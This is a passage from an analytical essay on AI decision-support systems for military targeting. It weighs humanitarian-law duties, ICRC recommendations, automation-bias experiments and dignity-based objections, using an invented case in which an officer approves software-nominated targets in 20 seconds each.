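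No single value of *d* fits all these results. They plausibly differ because only some of the people could check the advice against evidence. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, while the people in the drone simulation had only a memory of a brief image. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a supposed tank is a bus. But an officer who sees only the phone records is unlikely to notice, even in an hour, that the software has confused the courier's phone with his brother's.

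### Testing the requirements one by one

The table applies six requirements to the invented case, on the assumption that nobody examined the names before they reached the officer.

| Requirement | Does the case breach it? | Who could tell? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions, in humanitarian law | Probably, if the army could have checked more | A court or inquiry with the army's records | Yes |
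| No sole reliance on outputs, ICRC | Yes | Anyone who knows what the officer looked at | Not in itself, but it rests on binding law |
| Ability to challenge outputs, ICRC | Not because of speed alone | Developers and testers | No |
| Training, ICRC | No | The army | No |
| Tactical patience, ICRC | Not if the army considered it | The army's planners | No |
| Human due diligence, UN rapporteurs | Only if the army used to check more | Someone with the old and new procedures | Not in itself, but precautions do |

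The duty to take feasible precautions is the army's biggest legal problem. The army chose when to attack, and nothing forced it to approve 1,000 people in an afternoon. If it had 21 suitable officers, it could feasibly have spent ten minutes on each name. The army also knows that one nomination in ten is wrong. If the officer's check adds nothing, each person he approves still has a one-in-ten chance of having been wrongly nominated, although the law sets no threshold for how much doubt makes an attack unlawful.

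A court would need to know what else the army could have done that day, including how many officers were free and what other intelligence they could have consulted. The army holds nearly all of that information. A dead man's family might be able to show that he was a civilian, but that alone would not prove that the officer failed to take a feasible precaution.

The ICRC's rule against sole reliance covers the case most directly, because the officer has checked the output against nothing else. The army could try to comply by adding a second item to the screen, such as a recent photograph of the house, while keeping the approval time at 20 seconds. Whether that is enough depends on what other intelligence was reasonably available. If the army held an informant's report that the man was a teacher, a glance at the photograph would not satisfy the rule.

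The requirement that users be able to challenge an output falls mainly on developers, who could meet it with an interface that an officer with 20 seconds to decide has no time to use. In its 2025 recommendations, the ICRC doesn't explicitly ask commanders to give officers enough time. *Black Box Warfare* suggests that explanations make people evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully and also make them less averse to the software. Explanations could therefore increase the number of both good and bad approvals.

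A training requirement would not rule out approvals made in seconds. The army could teach the officer about automation bias for a month, and he could still approve each target on the list in seconds. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that training caused them, because the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI.

A warning by itself may do little. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by their share of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations for one type of image. Participants who were warned about AI errors misclassified 32 percent of those images, compared with 35 percent for those who got no warning and 4 percent for those who worked without AI. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when warned participants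 misclassified 15 percent and unwarned participants 24 percent.

The ICRC asks armed forces only to "consider" how to maintain tactical patience, so its recommendation would not rule out approvals made in 20 seconds. An army could consider a slower process, reject it, and still comply with the recommendation as worded.

The rapporteurs' phrase "lowered human due diligence" applies only if the army used to be more careful. It clearly fits if the invented army once spent a day on each person and now spends 20 seconds, but not if the army has always approved targets in 20 seconds, even though that is just as careless. The complaint is therefore more useful as evidence that the army breached the duty to take precautions than as a separate standard.

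Two requirements therefore count against the officer's conduct, and neither depends on how many seconds the officer took. The ICRC, the Advisory Committee and the rapporteurs don't limit the number of targets per reviewer or require armies to record rejections. The closest any of them comes to requiring such a record is the ICRC's request that after-action reviews examine how users "interacted with and responded to" outputs, which would be difficult without knowing which nominations they rejected.

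National policy doesn't necessarily rule out approvals made in seconds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. A voluntary political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on them to train people to mitigate automation bias. Like the ICRC's recommendation on training, it is compatible with approvals made at any speed.

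### The limits on autonomous weapons

The ICRC is much more willing to restrict quantities when no person approves each target. The table compares the ICRC's proposed rules for autonomous weapons with its recommendations on decision support.

| Subject | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Prohibited | Allowed, unless outputs feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously |
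| Number of attacks | Limited, with no figure | No limit |
| Duration and area | Limited, with no figure | No limit |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where there are none | No equivalent rule |
| Chance to intervene | Effective supervision and timely intervention, as far as feasible | Armed forces should consider slowing down |

The difference exists because the user of an autonomous weapon makes one general decision, and a limit on engagements restricts how much killing can follow from it. With decision support, an officer is supposed to decide on each target separately, so the number of attacks shouldn't matter in the same way.

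That reasoning depends on the officer making 1,000 decisions. If he approves every name because he trusts the software, he has made a single decision about all 1,000, and the case for a limit is as strong as for an autonomous weapon. It may be stronger, because the nominated targets are people. The ICRC's proposals would prohibit the army from using an autonomous weapon to attack any of them, but would allow an officer to approve all 1,000 if the army respected humanitarian law and the recommendations.

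The rules on automation bias differ less. The May 2025 version of the CCW draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. The ICRC asks developers of decision-support systems for much the same. But the CCW draft doesn't apply to the officer's software, and neither text sets a level of error that would count as failure.

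### The case for a short final check

The 20 seconds might come at the end of a long process, as in deliberate targeting. If analysts had already spent two hours on each name, 20 seconds could be enough for the officer to confirm that nothing had changed, and the army could meet the requirement to use other sources.

A long review before the final approval is a sound defence of approving a target in seconds, but an army that uses this defence has to account for the hours. Reviewing 1,000 names for two hours each takes 2,000 hours. If the army can show who did that work, the speed of the final approval hardly matters. If its analysts worked only 50 hours in total, they averaged three minutes per name, so the long review didn't take place.

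The analysts must also have been people. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers AI agents, built on language models, that combine sensor data, intercepted messages and intelligence reports for a commander. Such an agent can decide on its own which drone to send for another look, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to ask a person. If three cameras show four vehicles and a patrol reports a small convoy, the agent decides how to interpret the difference.

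Davidovic asks whether a human judgement would still be among the main things cited to explain and justify the attack. She thinks it would not if an AI agent had interpreted the information, even if a person made the final decision. She does not think real-time human oversight would solve this, because a person would need another AI tool to follow so much activity. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using such agents. If she is right, an army could not defend a short final check by pointing to earlier analysis done by its agents.

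Urgency justifies quick approval for some targets more than others, because the law requires only feasible precautions. If a rocket launcher will fire in 30 seconds, an officer who takes ten minutes to approve a strike will be too late to stop it, so any fixed minimum review time would need an exception for such attacks. Urgency is a weaker defence for quick approvals on a list of 1,000 suspected fighters, most of whom are at home, because those attacks are not all urgent.

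More human judgement doesn't always make an attack safer. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn give an opposite example, two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths.

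Supporters of the software also argue that it gives people more time for the judgements that matter. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, in a perfect world, users could leave technical details to the system and concentrate on questions such as compliance with humanitarian law. Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander, made a similar division in March 2026, saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

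A US Army corps reportedly used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. An army that saves so much labour could assign some of those people to review target nominations, use them elsewhere, or produce more nominations. The savings make careful review feasible but don't ensure that anyone carries it out.

According to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI systems in one of its experiments produced battle plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. But "viable" refers to matters such as fuel, timing and risk, so a viable plan can still target the wrong person.

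The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment in the same series, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody would need to read them all, and reading 6,000 for 20 seconds each would take 33 hours, so the software also has to choose which ones a person sees.

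### Rules on time, volume and records

Jessica Dorsey and three other academics want states to adopt safeguards that keep key legal assessments grounded in human judgement, to watch how software design gradually changes the way people think, and to use existing research on people working with machines. These measures would direct attention to the right problem. But they don't set a minimum review time either, so the army whose officer approves targets in 20 seconds could claim to agree.

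The experiments suggest more specific changes to the review. Holbrook and colleagues propose that people should deliberate before they see an AI recommendation, or see it only if they ask. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a related design, in which advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's own answer. People kept 83.85 percent of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but they also kept 40.83 percent of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

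This would be awkward to apply to nominations, because the officer knows that the software chose every name he sees. An army could mix in names that the software had not nominated, and hide the scores until the officer had judged the evidence. Reviewing names this way would take much longer than 20 seconds each.

The constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* implies a cap on the number of targets nominated. The army would decide how long a proper review takes for each kind of target, then limit nominations to what its reviewers can handle. A cap is harder to evade than a minimum review time, which an officer can satisfy by leaving a file open while he does something else. But the army would set the review time itself, and would set a short one if it were in a hurry.

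Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany have a different reason for limiting volume. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Even if every target is lawful, the total destruction could be far greater. Carefully reviewing each name would not prevent this, because it would remove only the mistakes.

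One of their proposals is to presume that a strike using decision support is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would remove many names from the officer's list before he saw it, especially those of junior fighters living with their families. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets are hard to define and that a fixed threshold could encourage the other side to hide its fighters among civilians. Both rules would also be new law, which states have shown little willingness to adopt.

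Recording decisions would be the easiest reform. The software could log when an officer opens a file, what he looks at and whether he approves the target. Suppose the software is known to be wrong about 10 percent of targets, and the officer never rejects a correct one. He would reject 20 targets in 1,000 if he caught a fifth of the errors (*d* = 0.2), and 80 if he caught four fifths (*d* = 0.8). An inspector who saw only three rejections in 1,000 would have good reason to ask questions.

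The total alone could still mislead, because an officer who rejected every twelfth name without reading it would also reach about 80 but would catch only about eight of the 100 errors. To distinguish him from a careful officer, the army could plant known errors in exercises, as *EduPanel* did, and count how many each reviewer finds. That would replace the invented values of *d* with measured ones and show whether ten minutes per name is better than 20 seconds.

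## Whether approval by a person answers the dignity objection

Suppose the invented army improves its software until all 1,000 people on the list are fighters it may lawfully attack, and each is alone when the missile arrives. The officer still spends 20 seconds on each name. Because the list contains no civilians, he would approve none even if he never opened a file.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argues that the dignity objection does not depend on wrong outcomes. It thinks error-free weapons are extremely unlikely, but says they would still raise concerns about dignity, because those concerns are about the process behind a killing. If that is right, approving an error-free list of targets in seconds may still wrong the people on it. Whether it does depends on how much of the objection still holds when a person approves each target.

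### The premises with an officer in the process

Heyns starts from the premises that a target whom an army may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity, and that dignity entitles him to be treated as an irreplaceable individual. An officer's approval changes neither premise. A machine still cannot understand what it means to take a life, but that matters less if a person makes the final decision.

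Heyns's premise that programmers decide in advance and in the abstract does not apply to an officer who decides about a named man on a particular night. Anyone who wants to extend his objection to this case has to argue instead that an officer who approves a nomination without considering it fails the target in the same way as a distant programmer does.

Whether approval by a person answers the objection depends on the remaining premise, that a killing respects dignity only if a human being has considered the particular case, could have spared the person and takes responsibility for the death. The officer with 20 seconds could have spared the courier, since nothing happens until he acts. This is the clearest difference from an autonomous weapon, but it matters little if he sees nothing that might lead him to refuse. A court may also hold him responsible, but Heyns wanted more than legal liability.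 In a passage of his 2013 report that Human Rights Watch quotes, he wrote that a person must "internalize" the cost of each life lost, which is hard for an officer who has barely read the target's name. And if he spent the 20 seconds checking that the target is a man, he has not considered the particular case at all.

*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) describes a report for Germany's Böll Foundation that separates the duties of those who kill from the rights of those they kill. The argument from rights is that a machine gives its target no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. This argument transfers badly to strikes that an officer approves, because a sleeping courier cannot appeal to the officer either, however long the officer thinks. The argument from duties is that a killing must be based on a considered and informed human judgement. An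 officer can breach that duty as easily as a programmer can, so it is a better basis for objecting to rapid approval.

### Two readings of the requirement

People who say that a human must make the decision to kill may mean one of two things. On the *decider reading*, dignity requires only that a human rather than a machine make the decision, so any human approval is enough. On the *consideration reading*, dignity requires that someone consider the case for killing this particular person, which a person can fail to do and still give approval.

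The decider reading has some philosophical support. Sharkey summarises a post by Pop on the ICRC's law blog, which discusses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of dignity as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. One could argue that being killed by a machine, a lesser entity, insults that rank. If so, even a careless human killer would remove the insult. However, Pop observes that opponents of autonomous weapons do not argue this way.

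Some also follow this reading in practice. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, grants that the refusal may be ethically valuable but objects that it makes the mere presence of an authorising human seem the central safeguard.

The decider reading may permit autonomous weapons too. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who holds that such weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only execute rules that people have programmed. If he is right, a human decides even when an autonomous weapon kills. Someone who accepts the decider reading and still objects to the weapon has to explain why the programmer's decision does not count. The obvious explanation is that the programmer never considered the person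 killed, but that explanation relies on the consideration reading.

A defender could answer that a human must choose the specific target but need not do so thoughtfully. The ICRC's 2021 test for autonomous weapons comes close to this. On this view, the officer chose the courier, while a programmer chooses only a category of target. But if the officer would have approved whatever name came next, he chose the courier only in a formal sense. A useful test of whether he considered the man is therefore whether anything about the man could have changed his decision. In the check that the Israeli officer B. described, a woman's voice could have changed the decision, but apparently little else could.

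The official texts use wording that supports both readings:

| Text | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Heyns's report, 2013 | "a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible" | Consideration |
| ICRC's ethics paper, 2018 | Over-reliance on an algorithm "would diminish the meaning" of the human decision | Consideration |
| Human Rights Committee, 2018 | Weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" | Consideration, since a thoughtless approval supplies neither |
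| ICRC's proposed rules, 2021 | A person chooses the specific target | Unclear |
| Human Rights Council's resolution, 2022 | The human element "remains central" | Probably consideration |
| Joint appeal of the ICRC's president and the Secretary-General, 2023 | Machines that take lives "without human involvement" | Decider |
| ICRC's guiding principle, 2025 | Systems must not "impair or displace" human decision-making | Consideration |
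| Secretary-General's own paragraphs, 2025 | Machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" | Decider |
| Advisory Committee, paragraph 8, 2025 | Algorithms tend to reduce human life to data | Consideration, or something stricter |
| High Commissioner, September 2026 | Weapons that take lives "without human involvement" | Decider |

The short public appeals mostly support the decider reading, perhaps because they were written about weapons that nobody controls, where the question of what a person in control must do does not arise. The longer texts mostly support the consideration reading, though only the Advisory Committee objects to algorithmic targeting in general on dignity grounds.

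### What better software cannot fix

Human Rights Watch applies its dignity argument only to autonomous weapons. In the same report, it criticises decision-support systems for unreliable phone data, bias and opaque outputs, which are mostly sources of error. But its dignity principle covers any "actor" who kills with no regard for what the victim's life is worth, which can include an officer who approves a strike.

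The organisation gives three reasons why autonomous weapons fail this standard. The first is that a machine cannot value human life, because it is not alive and has never lost anyone. The officer can value human life, so this reason does not apply to him. The second is that machines lack compassion, which makes most people reluctant to kill and so protects lives beyond what the law requires. The officer is capable of compassion, but he is unlikely to feel much for someone presented to him as a name and a score.

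The third reason is that developers reduce future targets to data points long before an attack, so nobody considers the value of the individual life either then or when the weapon fires. Developers of software that nominates targets also reduce people to data points. An officer can make up for this at the last moment by thinking about the man on his screen, but not by approving him as a target within seconds. So approval answers Human Rights Watch's argument only when the officer uses the abilities that the machine lacks.

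This limits what rules against error can achieve. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if campaigners object to autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters, the weapons become acceptable once people believe they can make that distinction. They therefore want campaigners to put dignity first. The same reasoning applies to the ICRC's recommendations on data, testing and cross-checking. An army with a perfect target list would still have to follow them, but it could say that most of the practical reasons for them had gone. It would also have less reason to let officers spend time on each name.

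Good judgement about the software does not meet the objection either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people of sound character and experience can responsibly use systems whose workings they cannot see. An operator can learn when to rely on a system, much as a handler learns when to rely on an animal. This could plausibly reduce mistakes. But an officer who has learned over several months that the list is always right has exercised judgement about the list, and may still know nothing about the courier.

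### Killing by routine

Renic and Schwarz make the fullest case for extending the objection to processes that involve people. In *Crimes of Dispassion* they argue that systematic killing degrades both its targets and those who carry it out. The British commander in the Second Boer War measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. US forces in Vietnam counted bodies, which encouraged them to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy. An intelligence source said analysts in the US drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector", which dehumanised him before anyone had asked whether killing him was legitimate.

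People made the decisions in all these cases, so Renic and Schwarz do not need to show that no human decided. Their argument therefore applies to decision support more easily than Heyns's does. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), they applied it to Israel's Gospel program, which supports decisions made by people. They called the comfort taken from keeping people in the process misplaced, because what matters is "humanity", by which they mean decency, restraint and a refusal to define the enemy too broadly.

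They take their account of how restraint fails from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied mass violence. He described three processes:

- **Authorisation:** people defer to an authority and take part in an action "without really making a decision". Renic and Schwarz think a computer system that seems neutral and superior can act as such an authority.
- **Routinisation:** the work becomes a procedure with few points at which a moral question could come up, and people attend to the details of the task and not its meaning.
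- **Dehumanisation:** people stop seeing the victims as human, and those who do the killing lose some of their own agency as well.

An officer with forty names to clear in a morning could experience all three. Kelman's phrase about not really making a decision also describes fairly exactly what the consideration reading forbids. B.'s remark that he added only "a stamp of approval" suggests that an officer can notice this happening to him.

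The historical examples do not show how much the system itself contributed, because soldiers in those wars also had orders, quotas and often racial hatred. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that hostility matters too. The *Black Box Warfare* experiments with Israeli military personnel are some evidence that people do not automatically defer to a computer, but they did not test what happens after weeks of routine.

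Renic and Schwarz also face the charge that opponents of autonomous weapons compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who hardly exists. They reply that human soldiers constantly fall short of the ideal but, unlike the machine, are capable of restraint. That reply does not help them with decision support, because the officer is capable of restraint. They have to show that the speed and volume of the work prevent him from exercising it. That will be truer in some armies than in others, although Renic and Schwarz think that systems built for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult.

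Villar goes further, arguing that the officer often cannot judge even if he wants to. When software displays collected information, people can still work out for themselves who is a lawful target. But software that generates targets selects which features are relevant and presents a finished result, so the approval becomes a "nominal input". On this view, approval could fail to answer the dignity objection even when the officer takes his time.

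Villar's argument is about the law and the duty of care, but it would also matter for dignity, since nobody can consider a man whose circumstances the system has left out. It seems too strong as a general claim, because an officer who can obtain the intercepted calls and the informant's report can recover much of the context, if he has the time. The argument is more convincing for systems that keep that material from him. Her distinction between displaying information and nominating targets suggests a remedy like the one in Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, which calls for a halt to the use of AI to generate targets.

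### Is dignity too vague to guide anyone?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher is the main critic of dignity arguments against autonomous weapons. As Sharkey summarises him, he complains that people use the word for the whole of morality, or simply to express revulsion. He would confine it to individuals and to a short list of basic rights:

- freedom from severe humiliation;
- a minimum of freedom to act and decide;
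- help in severe need;
- a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
- not being used merely as a means to other people's ends.

Birnbacher does not accept that an autonomous weapon demeans people just by being autonomous. He argues that a weapon can violate civilians' dignity by making them dread a threat they cannot predict or escape, and that remotely controlled missiles and drones can do this too. He worries less about soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out.

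On Birnbacher's account, approval by a person makes little difference. If the courier's neighbours know that an army is scoring everyone's phone records, they may be just as afraid even if an officer reads the files. Their fear would be a reason to object to the scoring, but the 1,000 fighters would have no special complaint about the 20 seconds.

Sharkey agrees that the concept of dignity is unclear. She notes that its meaning varies between cultures, periods and settings, and that the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion". She still thinks that autonomous weapons violate dignity, as do other weapons and technologies, so she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or understand a situation. That argument does not apply to the perfect list, so anyone who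 objects to approving the list in seconds needs an argument based on dignity or something like it.

Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and that the claim needs independent evidence. The best reply to both complaints is to state the requirement without the word "dignity". "Somebody must consider whether there is reason to spare this man" is clear enough for an officer to follow and an inquiry to investigate, even if people disagree about why it matters. But this reply does not show that the requirement is correct. It also doesn't help a lawyer who has only the existing texts, because a government can accept every reference to dignity in them and still choose the decider reading.

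In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to justify a prohibition. A case that is only just strong enough for that may not support an objection to decisions that a person makes.

### Artillery and split-second decisions

An artillery officer who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and a soldier in an ambush fires at a shape. Neither considers the case for killing a particular person, yet few people say that either violates the enemy's dignity. If dignity requires such consideration, as the consideration reading holds, most killing in war seems to violate it.

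Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, raise a similar problem for opponents of autonomous weapons, who have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They ask whether the objections to these weapons really differ from the objections to long-distance weapons that people guide. Some critics of war would say that all of these killings offend dignity. That position is consistent, but it gives an army no particular reason to change how it approves targets.

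Heyns's wording offers a better answer to the ambush case, because he asked for deliberation where it "may be feasible". A soldier under fire has no time to deliberate, but the army with a list of sleeping men chose how quickly to act.

There is another difference besides speed. Wood and Rebera argue that trained people often judge well without working through rules because they see what matters in a situation, and that something they were not looking for can stop them. They cite the "naked soldier" cases from the ethics of war, in which a soldier takes aim at an enemy he may lawfully shoot and sees him bathing or enjoying the sun. Some soldiers in that position have not fired. A targeting system may correctly identify such a man as a lawful target but miss what would make a person hesitate.

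A soldier who can see the individual can give him some consideration even in two seconds. The officer has ten times as long, but if he sees only a name, a score and a voice recording, almost nothing on the screen could make him hesitate. This suggests that a minimum review time alone would not satisfy the consideration reading.

Artillery is harder to explain. A defender could say that attackers owe consideration to whatever they select. A commander who selects a trench must consider whether to shell the trench, while an army that selects a man by his phone records and follows him home must consider the man. This fits the intuition that a target list is especially personal. But it has the awkward consequence that an army that attacks whole positions would owe less consideration than one that picks out individuals, even though the second army may well kill fewer people. The law on civilian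 harm limits the damage from this incentive to attack whole positions, but does not remove the incentive.

### Whether protecting more civilians respects dignity more

If autonomous weapons came to follow the law better than soldiers do, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths, and those civilians have dignity too. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller presses his critics on this point, saying he cannot tell whether they reject any comparison between humans and machines or doubt that machines would ever do better.

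A defender of the dignity objection has to give the first answer, at least in part, because the second would make the objection depend on performance again. Human Rights Watch's focus on process amounts to the first answer, and Heyns also gave it in his comparison with torture. Someone whose first concern is the number of lives lost will not accept this answer, and the debate seems unlikely to settle the disagreement.

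With decision support, however, the choice is less stark, because an army can keep accurate software and still require an officer to consider each person it nominates. He should be able to refuse nominations but not add any, so that he cannot attack someone the software has identified as a civilian, which is roughly the mistake the crew of the *Vincennes* made. Under that restriction, his review takes time and some lawful targets are spared. This can be serious, since a fighter he spares may go on to kill civilians, but it is different from giving up the software's accuracy.

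Considering each target also tires the people who do it. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete. They would let a commander hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of judgement for more important decisions, but only where no better option exists. By that reasoning, software that sorts drone footage, for example, could leave officers with more judgement for deciding whom to kill. Software that produces a thousand names in an afternoon leaves them with less, because they have to consider each name.

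The ICRC could adopt the consideration reading and still hold that AI can help protect civilians. It would have to ask the officer to consider, after finding an attack lawful, whether there is any reason to spare this person. It already asks for a similar judgement before detention. A government could reply that humanitarian law lets it attack a fighter without considering that question, and it would probably be right under the law as most states understand it. The ICRC would then have to propose the requirement as a new rule or as good practice, as it did with its ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
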